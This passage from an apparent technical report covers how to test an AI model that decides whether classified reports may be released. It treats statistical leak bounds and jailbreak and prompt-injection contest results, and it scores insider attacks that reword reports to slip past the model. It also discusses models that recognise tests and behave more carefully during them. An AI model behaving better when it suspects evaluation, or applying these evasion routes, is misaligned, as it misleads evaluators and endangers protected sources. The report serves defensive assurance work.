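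Easier review may also lead the organisation to release more reports. If it released five times as many, a model with half the reviewers' failure rate would cause two and a half times as many leaks. An absolute limit on the failure rate has the same weakness, because leaks can still rise with the number of reports. A limit on the expected number of leaks a year would avoid this, but a laboratory cannot test a model against such a limit without knowing how many reports each site will handle.

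The absolute limit is probably the better choice for the security target. A laboratory can test it without studying any particular site's reviewers, customers can use it to compare products, and it does not loosen when reviewers become tired or careless. The comparison with people fits better in accreditation, where an official decides about one site and can have its reviewers' error rate measured. A model with a certified limit of 0.1% is very likely an improvement on reviewers who miss 2% of protected reports, but that certificate is not enough to justify replacing reviewers who miss only 0.05%.

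## Statistical testing and how far it reaches

The draft requirement for the example system limits the false release rate to 0.1%. A laboratory could support that limit by testing the model on about 3,000 protected reports, if the model released none of them. Both this number and its weaknesses follow from a short probability calculation.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the model releases each protected report with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it withholds all n reports in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

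(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The example site handles 100 protected reports a day, or 36,500 a year. The table applies the rule to three possible limits, allowing ten minutes for one person to check each report.

| Bound on the false release rate | Average leaks at that rate | Protected reports needed, with no leak | Time for the site to produce them | Human checking |
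|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.5 a year | 3,000 | 30 days | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.65 a year | 30,000 | 300 days | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 365,000 | One in ten years | 1.09 million | 30 years | 182,000 hours |

The 182,000 hours are about 104 working years. The draft requirement asks for three reviewers per report, which would triple the figure.

The rule also often rejects good models. A model with a true leak rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the 1 in 10,000 limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 reports without a leak. To pass nine times out of ten, a model would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000. A developer worried about this can agree in advance to a longer test that allows a few leaks.

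### One leak, or many similar reports

If the model releases one of the 30,000 reports, the laboratory has to find the p at which zero or one leak would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, so the bound rises from 3.65 leaks a year to about 5.8. To bring the bound back to 1 in 10,000, the laboratory would need 47,400 reports in total with no further leak. To bring it down to one leak in ten years, it would need 1.73 million reports and 289,000 hours of checking.

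The laboratory has to choose the test beforehand. If it plans for 30,000 reports and extends the test to 47,400 only if it finds a leak, a model with a true leak rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developer retrains the model on the leaked report, the result is a different model and the count restarts at zero.

Similar reports weaken the evidence from a test, even when nothing leaks. Suppose the 30,000 reports cover 1,000 operations, with 30 reports on each. A model that fails to recognise one operation's code name may release all 30 reports on that operation. Statisticians often approximate this effect by dividing the number of reports by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 30,000 reports are equivalent to about 7,700 independent ones,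 and the bound is 14 leaks a year. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only 1,000, and the bound is 109 leaks a year. The ten-year goal would require 4.3 million reports even at ρ = 0.1.

A clean test gives no estimate of ρ, because there are no leaks to compare. The laboratory could avoid the problem by testing one report per operation, if the site has enough operations.

### The limits found for aircraft software

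Engineers encountered these limits long before neural models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, a single test machine would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing on 10,000 machines at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

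The example system's goal is much easier. At ten inputs a second, the flight software may fail on about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵, whereas a limit of one leak in ten years allows about 3 leaks per million protected reports. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. The release model qualifies because a protected report arrives only about every 14 minutes. If the model takes ten seconds to read a report, a hundred copies could read 1.09 million reports in about 30 hours.

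But somebody must also decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the system. Here a person has to read for ten minutes to judge each answer, so the supply of labelled reports limits testing, not computing power.

They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the reliability required for aircraft would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failure. Retraining a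 release model after each leak has the same drawback, and it is probably worse because retraining can change any of the model's decisions.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, with the caveat that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

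### What earlier evidence can add

The zero-failure rule ignores everything anyone knew about the model before the test. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, they found that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of a further period t without failure is

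t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count protected reports instead of hours, an example model that has passed 30,000 clean tests has a 45% chance of running for a year without a leak and an 8% chance of running for ten years without one.

An observer with earlier evidence can justify a tighter bound. In the simplest version of their formula, a prior belief counts as b earlier tests without failure, and the 95% bound becomes 3/(b + n). To reach one leak in ten years with 30,000 new tests, the prior would have to count as about 1.06 million earlier tests without failure. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example, in which an assessor who wants a median of a million hours to failure but tests for only a thousand must already believe the million-hour figure before testing.

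A different kind of prior gives a much more favourable result. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who can state how confident they are in a claim about failure. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the example model's false release rate is no more than 1 in 365,000, but has no opinion about what the rate would be if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, a wrong claim would mean that the model releases everything, so the expected rate before any test is about 1%, or 365 leaks a year.

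A model that bad would fail the test immediately. After 3,000 clean reports, the worst remaining case is a model that leaks in about 1 report in 3,000, and the expected rate drops to one leak in seven years. If the expert was initially only 50% sure, the same 3,000 reports leave an expected 3.5 leaks a year. A month of the site's reports can therefore be plenty or far too few, depending on whether the expert can justify being 99% sure.

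It is hard to see what would justify confidence at present that a release model reaches the required rate. The developer's record might help, but such records are short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, which is 92% after ten successes. "Success" here means that each earlier model reached the required rate, which nobody is likely to have established. Littlewood and Strigini also note that there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. The previous version of the same release model looks like the best comparison, but anyone relying on it has to explain why retraining changed nothing important.

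Another candidate is to combine two models, but testing each one separately on a few thousand reports does not show how often both will miss the same report. If each misses 1 protected report in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if their mistakes are independent. Experiments with separately written programs found that they fail together more often than independence implies, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. If one protected report in 10,000 contains a hint too subtle for either model, the pair will leak at least that often.

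Formal proofs could also support a prior, but for now they cover only the code around the model. Evidence from inside the model might eventually help, if researchers can quantify it.

### Forecasting leaks too rare to observe

Mechanical engineers can test a part beyond its normal load and rely on the safety margin. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software usually has no comparable measure of stress. A neural model has something like one, because it computes a probability of release even for the reports it withholds. Researchers have begun to use such probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

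In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many prompts was to produce a particular harmful answer. They took the ten riskiest prompts and converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions these scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce the harmful answer.

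A simplified version for the example model needs only two points. Suppose 1 protected report in 100 has a release probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these points, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6, and if the line is straight, it halves again with every further factor of ten. The riskiest report in 10,000 would then have a release probability of 10%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 32%. If the model chooses between two answers at temperature zero, it releases a report when the release probability passes 50%. The line reaches 50% at 1 report in 540,000, or one leak in 15 years.

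Using only 1,000 reports appears to greatly reduce the testing needed, but the forecast depends on the release probability of the 1-in-1,000 report. If that probability were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast would be one leak every three years.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of prompts up to a thousand times larger than the original. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They did not study what happens when the prompts themselves change. A forecast like this is a useful warning because it can show that leaks are likely before any has happened, but it is too uncertain to serve as a confidence bound.

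A model that rewrites reports could reveal the same secret in many different sentences, so no single score gives the chance of a leak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) deal with this by altering a model so that it misbehaves more often and sampling answers from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Repeatedly sampling the original model would take 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful, which for a release model would bring back the labelling problem.

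Other methods do not need the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts from random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and searches for similar prompts with even more extreme results. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four successive thresholds, behaviour beyond the last threshold has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, however, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A laboratory could use the method to compare two versions of a release model, but not to predict how many leaks would occur each year.

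*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that its highest risk scores can be forecast more accurately. *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of methods for producing examples of rare behaviour, reports that no earlier training method beats a simple baseline of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. Collecting those examples is hard if the model has never been seen to leak.

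### The State Department's cables

The US State Department already uses machine learning for release decisions, although the documents are 25 years old. An executive order makes classified records of historical value public at that age unless a review exempts them. The department trained a model on reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997.

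Reports of the result differ. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* (2023) gives around 96% agreement with reviewers, and FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* gives 97% to 99%. The head of the review programme wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that the model was right 99.29% of the time when it declassified a cable and 81.43% of the time when it kept one classified.

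The department then applied the model to all 121,536 classified cables from 1998. The model first marked 72,891 for declassification and 1,427 for continued protection, and left 47,218 for people to decide. After a round of checks and retraining, it could decide more than 91% of them. People eventually reviewed about 20% of the cables, and the department accepted the model's decision on the rest. The model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

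High overall agreement means little here, because only about 2% of the 1998 cables stayed classified. A program that declassified everything would have matched about 98% of the final decisions.

The department's quality checks are more informative. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) reports that reviewers checked 1,587 cables the model had marked for declassification and agreed with 99.9% of those decisions. After the retraining, they agreed with 99.5% of another 2,037. They therefore disagreed on one or two cables in the first check and about ten in the second. The 95% upper bounds on the disagreement rate are about 0.4% and 0.9% of the cables that the model would release.

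The false release rate, however, is a share of the sensitive cables, which are far fewer. If the department released 97,000 cables on the model's decision and 0.5% were mistakes, it released about 480 sensitive cables. It kept about 2,400 classified, which would mean the model released roughly one sensitive cable in six, or about one in four at the upper bound. This is a rough estimate, because reviewers may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. But the published checks are far too weak to support a false release rate of 0.1%. Even if the model had correctly withheld all of 2,400 known sensitive cables, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.12%.

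The department's tradeoff may still be reasonable, because most secrets become less sensitive within 25 years and the number of records to review is growing much faster than the staff. When someone at a public meeting asked about mistaken releases, the official Eric Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?" Withholding is more acceptable for current reports on a Secret network.

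### Changing reports and mistaken labels

The zero-failure rule assumes that the test reports are a random sample of future reports. The State Department did not rely on this assumption. Its reviewers first read a sample of the 1998 cables, and its data scientists retrained the model for new topics before running it on the full set.

A small change in the mix of reports can invalidate the bound from a large test. Suppose the example model has been tested on 30,000 reports without a leak, and a new operation then accounts for 2% of the next year's protected reports. If the model misses 5% of these, they alone will produce 36.5 leaks that year, ten times the bound from the test. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that there was no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The site could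 reduce the risk by having people decide on reports about new subjects until it has tested the model on those subjects.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers' labels are right. At the State Department, reviewers rechecked 405 cables that the model would have kept classified and agreed with only 58.1% of its decisions, although the team had expected 85%. Stehle and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewers misinterpreting the declassification guidance.

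Mistakes in labels do not cancel out. If reviewers mark a harmless report as protected and the model releases it, the test shows an apparent leak, and somebody will probably check the label and correct it. If the reviewers and the model both overlook a secret, no leak appears, so nobody checks. If s is the chance that reviewers recognise a leak when the model makes one, a clean test gives a bound of 3/(s·n). When reviewers recognise half of the leaks, 30,000 clean tests allow 7.3 leaks a year instead of 3.65. For a hint that no reviewer would notice, s is zero, so a larger test does not help.

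Finally, the rule assumes that nobody chooses the reports to make the model fail. Rewording alone can have a large effect. When Angell and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer rose in one case from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An insider searching for wording that works would do better than undirected paraphrasing, so resistance to deliberate attack needs its own tests.

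### Models that recognise tests

Current language models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently as a result, whereas ordinary software runs the same way in both. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier measured up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on tasks where models act as agents.

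Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models represent tests and real use differently internally, although nobody had trained them to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same distinction in all six models it examined.

Training seems to strengthen the tendency. OpenAI reports that its models reasoned more about how a task is graded or supervised as reinforcement learning went on. According to the news site Transformer, its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also produced many more references to being tested than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of the model less informative.

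A model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering or removing a model's internal signals that it was being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour. A release model could likewise be more careful with reports that look like part of an evaluation.

Suppose the example model leaks 1 in 1,000 of the protected reports it treats as real, and none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 99% of the laboratory's 30,000 test reports as tests, the expected number of leaks is only 0.3. The laboratory would then have a 74% chance of seeing no leaks and concluding that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is wrong by a factor of ten.

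A release model should be easier to test fairly than most. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a model's awareness of being tested may be unavoidable for some tasks, because models are probably not yet used for similar work. A release model, however, has one routine job. The laboratory can let it process the site's real reports as they arrive, with the same prompt and software as in normal use, and hold back its output until people have decided. Nothing in a report or its handling need then differ from real operation. Test reports written by another AI model would be a worse choice, since Li and colleagues found that the model behind a real session affected how much the session looked like a test.

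The trial would take 300 days to collect 30,000 protected reports, and reviewers would save no time while it ran. Eshra and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in OpenAI's method of simulating real use, which loses resolution when the behaviour is rare. Even a realistic trial would miss a model that changes its behaviour on a certain date, or after reading in a report that the trial has ended.

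## Testing by attack

An insider who wants to leak a secret will word the report to get it past the release model, so a low failure rate on ordinary reports is little evidence that the model would stop the leak. Evaluators have long tested systems against deliberate attacks by asking skilled people to attempt them.

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, includes a guideline that the team running these tests for division A have at least three people with computer science degrees, two of them at master's level. All had to be fluent in the programming language of the trusted computing base and to have taken the developer's course on the product's internals. Two had to have tested another system, and one had to be capable of work as difficult as adding a device driver.

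The team reran the developer's tests, then designed and ran at least 25 of its own. Testing took three to six months, and each member spent at least 50 hours on hands-on work, or 150 hours for a team of three. Division C required only five tests and 20 hours. As at B3, the product could pass with a few correctable implementation flaws but no design flaws.

The attackers could use design documents, source code and circuit diagrams, and faced only the restrictions placed on ordinary users. For the example system, the team would need the weights, the prompt, the training records and an ordinary account on the Secret network. It would also need an intelligence analyst, since a computer scientist may not recognise a sentence that reveals a source.

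### Flaw hypotheses and the old objection

Team members had to know the flaw-hypothesis method, which Clark Weissman developed at the System Development Corporation in the early 1970s. The attackers first study the documentation and list flaws the product might have. They rank the flaws by how likely each is to exist, how easy it would be to exploit and how much damage it would allow. They then test them in that order.

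For the example system, the list might include "the model is less strict in the second language" and "the model misses a source that two separate paragraphs identify together". The language flaw might rank first, because it is plausible and any bilingual insider could exploit it. In ordinary software, the team can often check whether a flaw exists by reading the code, but with a neural model, even 50 failed attempts don't rule it out, because the 51st wording might work.

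The standard objection to all such testing is Edsger Dijkstra's remark from around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Anderson had the same objection to teams of friendly attackers. Patel gives a modern version, which is that the Common Criteria divide an evaluation into prescribed work units, but nobody can write a work unit for finding an unknown flaw. The depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

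Patel gives the example of a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and connecting a paperclip to an internal line. No evaluator had thought of such a cheap attack. Testing at the highest attack potential also failed to catch the ROCA flaw.

This objection was tolerable under the Orange Book because A1 also required a simple mechanism and a verified design, and the attackers were looking for flaws that those had missed. A release model has neither, so the argument for its security has to depend much more on the attack tests.

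### How AVA_VAN.5 scores an attack

Evaluators judge a product against AVA_VAN.5, the vulnerability analysis at EAL6 and EAL7, by scoring each successful attack on five factors and adding the points. The factors and points below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). ISO/IEC published a new edition in May 2026, but Combitech's *Current certifications* lists 2026 certificates that still cite the 2022 edition.

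| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the total rises from two months to six; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy (under a day of access) 1, moderate (under a month) 4, difficult (a month or more) 10 |
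| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. A product fails AVA_VAN.5 if any attack that scores 24 or less succeeds. It can pass with known weaknesses if every attack that exploits them scores 25 or more.

The methodology includes an example about guessing a pass number. Users may choose among 5,026 four-digit numbers, and a lock limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Guessing the right number takes about 42 hours on average and needs no skill or special equipment, so the attack scores one point under Common Criteria.

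Suppose an insider wants the example model to release a report containing an informant's name. The developer built the example model from one that anyone can download, so the insider can practise at home on a similar model. The table gives scores for three ways of carrying out the attack.

| Factor | A hired expert works by hand | The insider uses an AI tool that writes attacks | The insider follows a recipe from someone else |
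|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, the prompt: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, rented processors: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24, high | 12, enhanced-basic | 1, basic |

The product fails against the expert's attack by one point. If the work had taken a third month, the attack would have scored 27 and not counted against the product. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. The drop from 24 to 1 is a larger problem, because the model has the same weakness in all three columns.

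### What changes when the target is a model

The need for time and expertise becomes a much weaker barrier, because software can try thousands of wordings overnight and an unskilled attacker can get the expertise from another model. Common Criteria allows for this in principle, noting that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack. Evaluators are also expected to turn each weakness they find into a step-by-step script that works on another copy of the product.

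According to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), an attacker who can query a model and see its answers may not need to know much about how it works. In special cases, the attacker can reconstruct the model from those answers.

The window of opportunity is the factor an operator can control best. Under the draft requirement, the system refers a report to a person after three versions. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, an insider therefore has about a 1.5% chance with each report, and every attempt is logged under the insider's name. This protection disappears if the attacker can practise on a close copy elsewhere and submit only the wording that works, so the developer has good reason to keep the final weights and prompt secret.

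The points also don't account for luck, although an evaluator may cite luck to justify a different rating. *FRAME* (2025), a scoring scheme for attacks on machine learning, includes an attack's success rate along with its feasibility and impact. In the example system, the success rate matters a great deal if an insider has three attempts, but hardly at all with thousands.

Standards writers are working on a better table. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the published case for the project, states that evaluators cannot apply the generic table to deep learning without changes or extra guidance. It proposes redefining the factors in terms such as the number of queries, the processor time and whether the attacker can see inside the model. It also counts about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, against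 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. A laboratory needs some way to choose which adversarial attacks to try.

The new table covers image recognition, though others may use it. It was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026). ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) announces an October talk by one of the editors. It says the team is also considering threats to language models and agents, and may later try its scores on a sample product. For now, a laboratory that scores attacks on a release model has to choose and defend its own adjustments.

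### Public contests and defences that attackers could study

Several large contests have measured how often people can make language models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts. Among sessions aimed at breaching confidentiality, 17.1% succeeded. The rate was 7.8% when attackers addressed the model directly and 29.8% when they put the attack in material that the model read from elsewhere. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a release model, whose input consists of other people's documents.

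The low success rate per attempt understates the risk from repeated attempts. When the organisers replayed a selected set of the attacks, the success rate rose close to 100% within ten tries for most models. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, which supports the low score for a reused recipe.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The attacks succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 chats, a rate of 3.2%. Participants could see the model's response before asking for a verdict, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. Because the second rate is four times the first, a laboratory has to state in its report which kind it uses.

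Layers of defence help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of protection. That is still far too many for a system that guards informants' names. The success rate was about 75% on tasks that involved extracting protected data and 82.5% on those that involved manipulating a model's output.

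Results also depend on whether attackers may study the defence first. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) warned that defences can give a false sense of security if an attacker who understands them can adjust the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A vendor's own figures from a fixed list of attacks are therefore weak evidence of security.

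### Bounties and government testers

Companies that sell general-purpose models worry mainly about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards against harmful requests. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain. A jailbreak is a different failure from releasing a secret, but in both cases a model has to judge text that an opponent has carefully worded.

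In 2024, Anthropic ran a bounty programme on safety classifiers, models that screen another model's inputs and outputs. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to win up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak, but this early version also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, the company opened a more usable version to the public for about a week. In an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The draft requirement for the example system limits how many harmless reports the model may withhold, and attack tests should use the model set to meet that limit.

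Government testers have published how long their first successful attack took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to attack two models released six months apart, though every system tested had weaknesses. UKTN (2025) describes the difference as a rise from minutes to several hours. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

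OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its next model, GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, a few of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. Automated search is cheap and worth doing, but a search that found no jailbreaks would be poor evidence that people will find none.

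The time an attack takes also depends on what the attackers want. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers' investment has made models much harder to jailbreak for some kinds of harmful request, while others still take about ten minutes. A team attacking a release model should measure its effort separately for each category of protected material, since the developer may have concentrated its defenses on only a few.

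### Correction and retest

The Orange Book required developers to correct the flaws that testers found. The testers then retested the product to show that the flaws were gone and that the corrections had introduced no new ones. Testers can easily repeat the old attacks on a release model, but retraining may change any of its decisions, so nobody can show that the retraining introduced no new flaws.

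Developers of language models often respond to a successful attack by adding or updating a separate filter. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5 after a US government directive. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government acted because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak. Anthropic restored the model with an updated classifier. According to CybersecAsia, the company said the classifier blocked that specific exploit in more than 99% of cases. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker making 300 automated attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

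If a filter can only withhold reports, and the release model's weights and prompt stay the same, adding the filter cannot cause any new release. The laboratory's earlier limit on the false release rate therefore still holds, and only the tests for withholding too many harmless reports need repeating. Retraining lacks this advantage, which is a strong reason for the example system to try a filter first and save retraining for weaknesses that a filter cannot handle.

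After either kind of correction, repeating the old attacks shows only that the developer has dealt with those attacks. OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but Penligent notes that the UK institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. With GPT-5.5, the institute could not verify how well OpenAI's final fixes worked. A laboratory should therefore give new attackers who have seen the corrected system at least as many hours as the first team had.

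People will also find flaws after the evaluation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. The operator of a release system has a similar problem. An analyst who notices that a certain phrasing gets past the model may hesitate to report it, because discovering it can look like an attempted leak.

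### What an attack report should contain

"The team attacked the model and found nothing serious" is worthless as evidence. A useful report on the example system would include the following:

1. The hours each person worked, their relevant skills, the number of attempts, and the computing time and money that automated tools used.
2. What the attackers could see and do: the weights, the prompt, the probabilities behind each decision, and how often they could resubmit a report.
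3. What counted as a success, who judged it, and how often the judge was wrong.
4. The rule for stopping, which the team must fix before it starts.
5. Every successful attack with its score, including those the developer has since corrected.
6. Everything unresolved, such as partial leaks, successes that the team could not repeat, and flaw hypotheses that it had no time to test.

Testers can easily overlook the error rate of the automatic judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compared such a judge with human reviewers. The judge missed 21 of 85 successful attacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the human-labelled samples contained no successful attacks, so the researchers could not estimate the judge's miss rate. A laboratory can reduce this problem by adding known successful attacks to the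 results the judge assesses.

A stopping rule lets a team quantify the result of a failed attack. If successes came at a constant average rate, the zero-failure calculation used for ordinary test reports would also apply to hours of attack. After T hours without a success, the team could say with 95% confidence that a success takes at least T/3 hours on average. This lower bound would be 50 hours for the Orange Book's minimum of 150 hours, and about 1,000 hours for Anthropic's first bounty programme.

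The rate is not really constant, because attackers learn from near misses and share what they find. The result therefore describes only one team with one set of tools. Reporting it is still far better than leaving the amount of effort unstated, but it is misleading if the team stops testing whenever it suits the schedule.

### Whether effort is a usable measure

FAR.AI makes the best recent case for measuring security by the cost of breaking it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running several hundred thousand prompts against four models in July 2026. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack that worked across every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, while for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol FAR.AI found none below an estimated $14,000. No plausible error in the method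 would erase a gap of more than a hundredfold, and a buyer could not learn of that gap from any list of security features.

*AI Security Leaderboard* points out that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks gives a misleading average cost, because many of the jailbreaks may be small variations on one idea. If $10,000 produced 100 variations of a single attack, the average would be $100, but an attacker starting from nothing might need nearly the whole $10,000 to find the first.

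The argument against relying on such figures is that they go out of date quickly. The $14,000 applies to a low-effort attacker using one toolkit, and FAR.AI found that expertise could multiply the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold on some models. Once someone publishes a successful attack, the cost for everyone else falls to almost nothing. Common Criteria accounts for a milder form of this problem. When evaluators assess a product that contains an already certified component, they must reconsider the component's old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit.

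The measure should carry a date because it ages, but it is still worth using. The smart card industry has kept attack-potential scores useful by maintaining a table for its own technology. A low cost to break is also informative immediately, because later progress by attackers can only make an unchanged model easier to break. If a release model costs $58 to break, an official could reject it without further analysis.

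A high attack cost is much weaker evidence. An intelligence service would pay $14,000 for an informant's name, and an attack at that price could easily score below 25 points, the minimum at which AVA_VAN.5 allows an attack to succeed. For the example system, the laboratory could repeat the attacks every three months with the best tools then available, and the official could rely on each result only until the next is due. Even then, the figure would be the lowest price among the attacks the team thought of, and an opponent may think of a cheaper one.

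## Evidence from inside the model: interpretability and proof

Attack tests can show how much effort one team needed to get past a release model. The highest assurance levels also require evaluators to understand the design well enough to predict what the product will do with untried inputs. For ordinary software, evaluators get this understanding from specifications, proofs and code. Researchers have two rough equivalents for neural models. They can prove properties of a network's arithmetic, or study its internal workings and try to explain them.

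### How a verifier bounds an output

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. Much of the research concerns networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

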